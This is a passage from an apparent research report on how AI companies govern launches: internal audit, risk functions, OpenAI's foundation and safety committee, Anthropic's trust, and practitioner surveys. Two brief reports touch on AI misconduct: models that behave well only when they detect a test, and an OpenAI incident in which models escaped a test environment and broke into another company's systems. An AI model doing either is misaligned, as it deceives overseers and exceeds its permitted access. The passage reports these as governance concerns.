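The first line is the people who build the product and manage its risks, from research leads and product managers up to the chief technology officer or chief scientist. The second line is specialists who help and challenge them, such as risk managers and compliance lawyers. A chief risk officer leads the risk managers and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee.

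Schuett recommends making one executive ultimately responsible for risk on the product side, because two could each leave it to the other. He also advises against giving second-line duties to existing safety or ethics teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Lawyers belong in the second line only if they advise without making the decisions.

Real jobs do not always fit these divisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores 12 companies' published safety policies, leaves open which line Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belongs to. The officer approves training and deployment decisions and oversees the policy that governs them. An officer who approves a launch shares responsibility for it, and so is badly placed to judge whether the approval was sound.

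### One launch, from product team to board

The invented chatbot from earlier, which failed its final safety test a week before release, shows how the model would work.

The product team produces the evidence. The engineer supplies test results, and the manager adds a risk register, which lists what could go wrong, how likely and serious each problem is, and who deals with it. The team also writes a model card, a short document on how the model was built, how well it performs and what it is for. The manager can most easily change the outcome at this stage, by ordering the easier rerun and entering only its result of 0.5 per cent.

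Staff in the risk function compare the file with the guideline, ask about gaps and write an opinion. If they receive only the file, they see a pass. Schuett cites critics who point out that risk staff may not realise they see only what the product side shows them. A manager can also leave them too little time by sending the file the night before the launch meeting, and senior managers can cut their numbers.

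If the risk staff can open the testing software's own records and find both results, the chief risk officer can object in writing but has no veto under the model, so the chief executive can launch anyway. The officer can then take the matter to the board's risk committee, though that means a quarrel with the chief executive. A company could add a veto to its rules, but the officer would then share responsibility for every launch that went ahead.

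Internal audit reports on whether the testing process works. An auditor would notice that the guideline does not set the number of attempts and that the launch form omits the settings. But even the fast reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks, so the report would reach the board long after the release. Managers can delay it further by answering questions late or withholding records. The board approves the list of subjects to audit, which should stop a manager from removing one, but a chief executive who is close to the directors may still influence the list.

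The board can order changes or replace the chief executive. Its outside members work part-time and depend on others for information, so they may not hear about the dispute before launch day unless the chief risk officer goes to them. Once the manager has asked to launch, only the chief executive and the board can stop the chatbot.

### How internal audit informs the board

Directors who rely on executives for information may hear only what the executives think they want to hear. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that the board receive two separate reports, one from the chief risk officer on how large the risks are and one from the chief audit executive on how far to trust that account. In the chatbot case, the risk officer might report a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, and the auditor might report that teams can lower this figure by changing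 a setting.

Schuett gives several reasons why a company's tests may mislead its directors. The company may not test for some dangerous abilities. Laboratory results may not hold in the real world. The people who build a model often test it as well, and may play down bad results. A model might behave well only because it detects the test. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge overly favorable interpretations. They could also check whether staff follow the company's safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities. Staff have a strong reason to judge safeguards adequate if the framework would otherwise require a costly pause.

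Internal auditors could also hear from employees who fear retaliation. They are independent of the employees' managers, and because they work inside the company, employees can discuss secret material with them.

Schuett concedes that an audit unit slows a company's work. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the methods, perhaps delaying the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay could benefit the company too. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about 100 billion dollars in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Audit units can also fall short because senior managers may win auditors over informally, deadlines may rush their work, and few people know both auditing and AI.

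The evidence from other industries is weak. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces harm, although in a 2015 survey three quarters of the internal audit professionals who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Several studies link internal audit on its own to stronger controls and better detection of fraud. In a German survey, 37 chief audit executives reported that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit, so the result rests on auditors' accounts of managers' opinions. A study of Denmark's 500 largest companies linked first-line and second-line practices to better financial performance, but financial performance does not measure harm to the public.

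Banks that used the model still had scandals, though they may have applied it badly. The model's critics explain this by arguing that product staff earn more by taking risks, risk staff work too closely with them and often know too little to challenge them, and everyone may assume that someone else is checking. Schuett thinks the model can still work, depending mostly on how a company sets it up. His case for using it in AI companies rests on plausibility, since he had no data from companies that had tried it.

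### Auditing one product from start to finish

"Internal audit" can also mean any audit that a company's own staff conduct. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, describe such an audit for a single AI product in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The audit runs alongside development and ends before the launch decision. The auditors judge the product by the company's published principles, since the industry had no agreed standard.

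| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the product is for and whom it could harm | Product team: requirements and a statement of principles. Auditors: an ethical review and a social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Identify who built what, interview staff and begin listing possible failures | A map of the people involved, an overview of the system and interview findings |
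| Artifact collection | Check that the development records are complete | Auditors: a checklist. Product team: model cards and datasheets, which describe how it gathered the data |
| Testing | Try to make the product fail | Auditors: test results and a chart rating each risk by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs | Both: a plan to reduce the risks. Auditors: a summary report, drawn from a file of all the records |

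The method of listing possible failures comes from aerospace engineering. The auditors note the consequences of each way the product could fail, so that they can test the most serious failures first.

Raji and colleagues work through audits of two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The audit finds that this seemingly low-stakes product may exclude autistic people and people from cultures where smiling for photographs is less usual. The training photographs also skew young, with 77.8 per cent showing people aged 45 or under. The company could retrain the model on more varied faces, make the automatic trigger optional and then launch.

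The other product helps officials screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The audit might lead the company to stall or cancel this project.

The auditors send their report to the company's leaders, who decide whether to launch and can go ahead despite its findings. The product team helps write the repair plan. The process begins only after someone has chosen a product to audit, and Raji and colleagues leave that choice outside their framework. A manager who gets a product classed as low-risk could therefore avoid most of the process.

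They describe the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and argue that AI development needs to slow down. They also admit that employees who audit their own company share an interest with it, so an audit can become a way of managing the company's reputation. They don't settle how bad a result must be to block a launch. For example, if a product works less well for some groups of people than others, engineers will ask how large a gap the company accepts. The records are probably the most useful part, since a complete file would have exposed the chatbot rerun.

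### Inside the team or apart from it

Reviewers inside a team see problems early and understand the work, but they share the team's deadlines and may depend on its manager for promotion. Reviewers outside the team can object more freely, but they learn less about the work and often get involved late. Critics of the three lines model make both complaints, saying that risk staff are too close to the people who make the profits and that internal auditors are too slow to intervene.

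A reviewer inside the team may notice a flaw but not raise it, while a separate unit is more likely to miss it. Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewer notices 90 per cent of serious flaws but raises only 30 per cent of those when a deadline is near. The company then hears about 27 per cent of the flaws. If a separate unit notices 40 per cent and raises 90 per cent of those, the company hears about 36 per cent. If the company uses both and they work independently, it hears about 53 per cent.

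If the reviewer in the team passes everything to the separate unit, which then raises the objections, the company hears about at least 81 per cent of the flaws, because the reviewer no longer needs the courage to object. This works only if the product team keeps talking to the reviewer. If engineers start to treat the reviewer as an informer and hide their doubts, the reviewer may notice only 40 per cent of the flaws, and the share the company hears about through the reviewer falls back to 36 per cent.

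The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a company's failures come mostly from ignorance or from pressure. A product team that does not know about a harm needs an expert working with it, but if the team knows and launches anyway, it needs someone whose pay and promotion the product manager does not control. The chatbot case is of the second kind, since the engineer already had the first result.

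Some proposals combine independence with knowledge of the work. Schuett and colleagues suggest that ethics board members could attend project meetings, which would let them learn about the work without joining the manager's chain of command. Gomez and colleagues point out that auditors hired from a company's safety teams may have to check controls they recently designed. Banking guidance addresses this with a cooling-off period, during which auditors may not examine their former work. This protects their independence but keeps some of the best-informed people away from the systems they know.

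### Recent recommendations for AI developers

Gomez and colleagues recommend that an AI company employ its own chief audit executive, who brings in outside specialists for difficult subjects. The company's own auditors know its systems and can see the most sensitive material, while the outsiders add skills and credibility. The arrangement needs a clear division of work, or each side may wrongly assume the other has checked something. A wholly external audit firm would look more independent, but the company would have to share more secrets with it, and the firm might want to sell the company other services.

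Auditors can examine models, the technical systems around them and the company's decision-making. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, delay launches the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of decision-making are cheap and last longer, but they can miss what happens in practice. In 2017, for example, the American credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it left known software flaws unrepaired and attackers exploited them.

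Gomez and colleagues think an annual audit is enough for decision-making and other things that change slowly. High-risk areas may need one every three or six months after a serious incident. Automatic checks could monitor logs and access controls continuously, which would also spare engineers repeated requests for documents. If a company releases a major model every 110 days, an auditor who examines one release a year covers about 30 per cent of them, so continuous checks could matter more than a faster audit cycle.

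Auditors also need access to evidence, some of which is a likely target for theft, such as a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and short, monitored sessions. If a company still refuses access, the auditors should tell the board they can give only limited assurance. These recommendations draw on auditing standards and experience in other industries, not on trials inside AI companies.

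Few AI companies have publicly committed to such an audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the 12 companies zero for internal audit, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent, because its internal audit covers its framework. Eight companies scored zero on whether they have an executive risk officer, and none scored above 50 per cent for a central risk function.

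The scores are based on published documents, not practice. Schuett observed in 2022 that the big technology companies all seemed to have internal audit units, so a zero for Amazon or Meta probably means the company has not publicly assigned those auditors to check severe AI risks. The evaluation suggests that the governance gap may be largely a failure to adopt methods that banks, airlines and nuclear plants already use. Measuring the risks of advanced AI, however, may require methods that do not yet exist.

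## Boards, trusts and published safety frameworks: what company documents say

In the chatbot case, only the chief executive and the board could stop the launch once the manager had asked for it. At most companies shareholders choose the board, and they usually want the product on sale. The founding documents of OpenAI and Anthropic each give a body with a public mission the power to choose directors. Such documents are good evidence of who holds a power, but much weaker evidence of whether the holder would use it when a delay costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

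### Public benefit corporations and who can enforce their purpose

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit written into its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

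Being a public benefit corporation mainly gives a company's directors more freedom. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Twitter as an example. Elon Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

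The duty to use that freedom is weak. Under Delaware's statute, directors meet it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that not every sensible person would reject. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they must hold 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth 2 million dollars if that is less. Before Anthropic's listing in November 2026, Reuters expected a valuation of 1.5 trillion dollars, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Two per cent of that would be 30 billion dollars, so the 2-million-dollar threshold makes a suit possible for a wealthy investor. Users and the affected public cannot sue under this rule, and few investors would sue over decisions that increased their returns.

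Jensen's objection to stakeholder theory applies here too, because the statute gives no rule for trading off the three interests against one another. There is also little experience to draw on, since the few listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than either AI company.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

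OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work better than people) benefits all of humanity. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors and replace them "at any time". Those directors can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who sits on the boards of both bodies. An earlier board dismissed him in 2023, and Fortune (2026) reports an argument that this harmed safety because he returned and the directors most concerned about safety left.

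OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business after pressure from two state attorneys general, who could intervene because the parent is a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are everyone. California's supervises charitable assets in that state. Both agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

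The most important commitment is that OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. This is stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. In the earlier table of invented scores, launching the chatbot scored 21 and delaying it scored 19 with equal weights. Removing the investors' column, as this commitment would require, changes the scores to 12 for launching and 13 for delaying.

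However, the rule applies only if someone classes the decision as a safety issue. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that his committee's concerns extend beyond catastrophic risk to the whole range of safety and security issues in widely used AI. OpenAI has not published its own definition of a safety issue, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring. Without one, outsiders cannot tell which launches the rule covers.

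The committee is the strongest check on a launch described in OpenAI's documents. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Under the memorandum, the Foundation and OpenAI Group must also sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions. In the chatbot case, such a committee could refuse the launch even after the rerun produced a pass.

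But it would need to know about the first result. Kolter may attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings, and he receives the same safety information as the directors. If managers show the directors only the 0.5 per cent figure, he sees only that figure too. The memorandum does not oblige anyone to send him the underlying test records.

### Who decides an ordinary launch at OpenAI

Most launches probably depend on decisions that employees make before the committee hears about them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees judges which threats to plan for, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide whether to accept them, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The group resembles the internal review committees described earlier,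 while the Safety and Security Committee is closer to an ethics board with a binding vote.

The legal force of the group's role is uncertain. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with a California law and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI risks penalties under the California law if it breaks this framework, which leaves out the advisory group's responsibilities and mostly covers models released outside the company. The Preparedness Framework goes further, but breaking it carries no such penalty. As of September 2026, the Preparedness Framework did not mention the committee's power to halt a release, which OpenAI had agreed to with the attorneys general almost a year earlier.

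Court testimony suggests that the committee uses its power. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had delayed others by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

The committee's delays partly answer a criticism from Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the delays were too short to hurt the business much.

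### Who oversees the committee

The members of the Safety and Security Committee are also directors of the Foundation, and the Foundation's board can change the committee's authority. The Foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change, but does not need his consent. It must also give him 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for OpenAI Group or the loss of its right to appoint directors. In that time he can review the plan with outside experts at the Foundation's expense. A court in San Francisco would settle disputes over the memorandum, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general kept the right to go to court. Users who think OpenAI has broken the agreement can complain to them, but the memorandum gives users no rights of their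 own.

The Foundation's board must also meet the attorneys general's expectations about who supervises whom. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that in 2025 nearly all of the board's members were also directors of OpenAI Group. Kolter was the only exception, so everyone else on his committee also sat on the board whose decisions the committee reviewed. A director who holds both positions has to consider the company's revenue in one role and disregard it in the other. The memorandum's main remedy is annual training on the two sets of duties.

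OpenAI also promised that within a year it would have at least one more director who serves only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends OpenAI Group's board as a non-voting observer, which appears to fulfil the promise. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He is therefore unlikely to approve a launch merely out of loyalty, but his appointment does not give the committee a majority of members from outside the company's board.

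Time and staff are another limit on the committee's oversight. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee OpenAI Group. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part that ensures safety. The Foundation also funds its charitable work from a stake in OpenAI Group worth nearly $200 billion. A costly delay could therefore reduce the money it has to give away, and separating the boards would not remove this conflict.

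### Anthropic's trust

In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with no financial stake in the company, and gave it the power to choose directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They hold one special share that pays nothing and that they cannot sell. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's power to choose directors would grow over time until it covered a majority of the board.

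In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who designed the trust described it as an attempt to adjust corporate governance for a company developing powerful AI. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the trust's details and that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. Anthropic's prospectus, which it had to file with regulators before selling shares to the public in 2026, disclosed much of the arrangement.

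The trust's majority turns out to depend on one seat. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes how Anthropic fills its seven board seats:

| Seats | Who chooses the director | Who can block the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust | Nobody |
| 3 | Shareholders, among whom the founders hold a majority of votes | Nobody, since the founders can outvote the rest |
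| 1 | The trust nominates | The board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control |

If Anthropic's trustees believed the company was about to release a dangerous model, they would have no vote on the launch. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They can replace three of the seven directors, but three votes are not enough to order a delay. They would also need the vote of the seventh director, whom they cannot remove without the consent of the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, is to sit on that committee. The seventh director's vote therefore decides whether the trust's side or the founders' side has a majority.

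The founders' power comes from another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four of them can decide a shareholder vote against every other investor. The blogger thezvi concludes from a close reading, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on certain matters through a separate class of shares, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

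Anthropic's managers, in particular its Responsible Scaling Officer, make ordinary launch decisions, as managers do at OpenAI. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. Thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic then, but doubts that it has enough expertise in AI safety to do more than govern the company well. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share passes to someone else. Directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if that happened.

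### What Anthropic told investors about mission and profit

Anthropic's prospectus introduces the company's mission near the front as the "Company Purpose", a term that appears 42 times in 318 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The company warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the public benefit, even if this reduced the value of the shares in the near term. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes an earlier draft, which mentioned decisions that could conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Anthropic also said that the trust's and founders' interests might differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

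These warnings make a costly safety decision easier to defend, because a shareholder who has read them can hardly claim surprise, but the warnings do not commit the company to making one. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic also wrote, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

Thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. He says the company would slow development of the most advanced AI only if the whole industry did, and that it told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed to build AI that helps improve itself. The model of a race between developers predicts this reluctance to slow down alone. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

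OpenAI and Anthropic have opposite weaknesses. OpenAI's directors must leave profit out of safety decisions, but most of them have also been directors of the body that supervises them. Anthropic's trustees are more clearly independent, but its directors may weigh profit against safety, and the trust needs a seventh director whom the founders can help to choose.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

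The other large American developers have no foundation or trust above their boards. Their 2025 safety frameworks left launch decisions to executives or internal councils, so who can overrule those people depends on who holds the shareholder votes. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that Anthropic was preparing to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from pressure from outside shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg has similar protection at Meta, where he holds a majority of the votes. SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power with Elon Musk when it listed its shares in 2026, according to The Straits Times.

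| Developer | Who has the most say over the board | Can the board remove the chief executive against that person's wishes? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Only until the Foundation replaces the directors |
| Anthropic | The trust and the founders, with one shared seat | Yes, if the seventh director sides with the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold most of the votes at its owner, Alphabet | Only until the two founders replace the directors |
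| Meta | Zuckerberg, who is also chief executive | In practice, no |
| Microsoft | Shareholders in general, with one vote per share | No single person has a controlling vote |
| xAI | Musk, who is also chief executive of SpaceX | In practice, no |

At Meta and xAI, the person who can approve a launch also controls the votes that could remove him. Outside shareholders can object, but they have little power to change anything. Activist investors at Meta raised child safety at annual meetings for years while the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about child safety.

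Microsoft is the closest to an ordinary company. Its investors could replace directors for delaying too many profitable launches as easily as for approving a reckless one.

### Studies that score company documents

In 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on subjects such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting what they can do. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what 16 companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

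As with the internal audit scores, a zero may only mean that a company has published nothing, and companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret. The study can show that outsiders cannot check the promise, which matters for accountability. But a high score does not prove good conduct either.

For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had a panel of outside experts grade eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. The panel used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

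The grades depend on how the panel weighed very different things, such as published test results and plans for AI that does not yet exist. They also go out of date quickly, since both OpenAI and Anthropic changed their frameworks or governance during 2026.

A company's risk management rating can change when the wording of its policy changes. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that issues such ratings, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, according to the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic had replaced some numerical thresholds in its safety framework with descriptions, which are harder for an outsider to check. The lower score reflects this loss of a clear standard, not the release of anything more dangerous.

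Not For Private Gain took a narrower approach in September 2026 and checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general one by one.

| Verdict | Commitments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The committee can halt a release |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | A contract gives the committee a right of approval |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety issues |
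| Uncertain | 1 | Independent directors run three board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | OpenAI Group publishes an annual report on its mission |

Although the campaigners had opposed the restructuring, they had to presume compliance in eight cases because there was no public evidence of a breach. One of these cases is the contract on the committee's right of approval. OpenAI has not published it, so outsiders do not know whether the committee must approve every major launch or only those referred to it.

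The doubt about the rule that directors consider only the mission comes from an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Employees had noticed warning signs weeks earlier. The campaigners question whether OpenAI put safety first because of this, but the directors might have considered only the mission and misjudged the danger, or might never have heard about the warnings. Choosing between these explanations would require records of what staff told Kolter's committee, when they told it and what it did. The same records would show which two models the committee delayed and what OpenAI gave up by delaying them.

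## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

Company documents rarely show what staff told their superiors before a launch or what happened to their warnings, so researchers have interviewed and surveyed staff, mostly engineers, product managers and responsible AI staff. The answers are fairly consistent. Companies now employ more people to prevent harm and have written more rules for them, but staff say that a release tends to take priority over a safeguard that would delay it. Interviews are good evidence of how this happens, but much weaker evidence of how often it does.

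### A review of 161 studies

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who develop AI in companies. They began with 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer science databases by keyword. They then checked the first 300 results of each query in broader academic databases, such as PubMed and Web of Science, and followed citations to and from relevant papers until they found nothing new. The search covered papers from 2018 to August 2025, and the earliest study included was published in 2019.

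The review included studies in which researchers questioned people in industry about their work on AI or observed that work. It excluded papers that only presented a tool, and studies whose participants all worked in government or universities. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the papers, with an average of 27 participants, and surveys in 28, with an average of 201. In 26 they ran workshops for about a dozen people. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks questions as they go, and only two reported controlled experiments. Nearly all the evidence in the review is therefore self-reported.

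Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for inclusion. Microsoft sells AI products, so it stands to gain from a finding that the industry has improved. But the reviewers reported a good deal that reflects badly on the industry, which makes favouritism less of a worry.

The papers' choice of technologies and participants is a bigger limitation. Most study older AI that sorts or predicts, and few before 2025 looked at generative AI, which produces text or images. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers should study next. The findings therefore apply mainly to responsible AI staff and much less to the safety staff who test advanced models for severe risks. They also come mostly from Western countries, and only nine papers included participants from Asia.

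### More roles and rules, but little priority

In the studies from 2019 to 2022 that the review covers, many developers did not see fairness or transparency as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Those who tested for unfairness often found it by chance or after outsiders complained. Since 2023, researchers have met engineers, designers and policy analysts whose official job is responsible AI, and teams with regular procedures for testing fairness. Some companies have made their guidelines compulsory, with checklists and internal audits. At a few, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

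The best evidence of change comes from a study by Emmanuelle Vaast, which Deng and colleagues describe. She interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported a shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Most other comparisons over time use different people in each period, so a change in who answered could look like a change in attitudes.

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention companies giving responsible AI work less priority than building and releasing AI. This complaint appears from the earliest studies to the latest. Responsible AI teams are understaffed, and they often have to work within the deadlines and budgets of the product teams they are checking. Participants in studies from 2024 and 2025 said they only had time for superficial bias tests. Leaders often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a release. Staff at start-ups found it even harder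 to get support because their companies were struggling to survive.

More than 120 papers also describe a lack of training, even among people whose job is responsible AI. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data, which often fails because other details, such as occupation, can reveal a person's sex. In another, practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. Similarly, the manager in the chatbot case changed the number of attempts until the test gave a pass.

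The 120 papers with this complaint are about three quarters of the papers, not of the companies. A paper counts whether one participant complained or all of them did, and researchers who study obstacles naturally ask about them. The complaint turns up in many places and across the whole period, but the count does not measure how often a typical company neglects this work.

A company can create formal oversight roles and still treat oversight as a low priority, because it can create a job without giving the person in it any power. Sociologists call this decoupling. A policy may have little effect on daily work, or staff may follow it without achieving its purpose.

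### Nobody's job, and nobody's bonus

In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). All worked on responsible AI in some form, but 11 did so as volunteers on top of their official jobs. More than half worked alone.

The most common problem was that nobody was accountable for the work. One interviewee said that people responded to new concerns by asking, "Whose job is this?" Several senior interviewees thought managers had listened to them only because of their rank. A data scientist who volunteered with the responsible AI team had noticed ethical problems but found it hard to communicate between that team and their own managers. In several companies, leaders set up a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in models that were about to go into use.

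Incentives were the other main obstacle. Most interviewees saw a mismatch between their organisation's mission and what it rewarded. Product teams tracked clicks, new users and revenue, and responsible AI staff struggled to express their work in those terms. Many volunteers did not know how to mention this work in their performance reviews. This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, since prevented harms are hard to measure.

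Formal processes did not always solve this. Some organisations had begun to give managers or review boards a say over ethical issues while keeping rigid targets that discouraged staff from raising them. Rakova and colleagues also noticed signs of stress when they asked interviewees about accountability. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020, but the researchers did not establish why.

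The researchers then held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an invented company with the same problems. Several groups wanted a right of veto at many levels, from individual employees, protected as whistleblowers, to review committees and the board, and thought nobody should be able to overrule a decision to stop. This goes much further than the three lines model, in which even the chief risk officer can only object. But the participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their support for a veto is weak evidence of what product managers would accept.

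### Asked late and without authority

Colleagues are often friendly to responsible AI staff but still ignore them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at large technology and consulting firms. Interviewees described engineers and product managers who were happy to help until it took time. One said nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams told her they had to get to launch.

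Product managers controlled the time and the money. Responsible AI staff usually had no budget, so when a dataset was flawed, they tried to persuade the product team to pay for a better one. Senior managers set launch dates with investors in mind. One former engineer said that "no VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way" of a launch.

Teams often asked for a review after training the model and shortly before releasing it. By then, a serious objection meant either rushing to fix the product or delaying its release. Staff had much better experiences when they joined while the team was still deciding what to build. Some thought that certain features should not use AI at all.

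Targets weakened late objections further. One participant had been an intern on a team that proposed limits on a company's platform to reduce harm. To get the limits adopted, the team had to show convincingly that the company would lose more money without them than with them. He never saw anyone produce such evidence. This rule favours the launch. If a product has a 20 per cent chance of causing a harm that would cost the company 10 million dollars, the expected loss is 2 million. Prevention is worth paying for if it costs 1 million, but a manager who wants proof will count the uncertain harm as zero.

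Engineers also complained, reasonably, that when staff recommended fairness tests, often nobody could tell them what score they needed, such as 80 or 85 per cent, because neither the law nor the company had set one.

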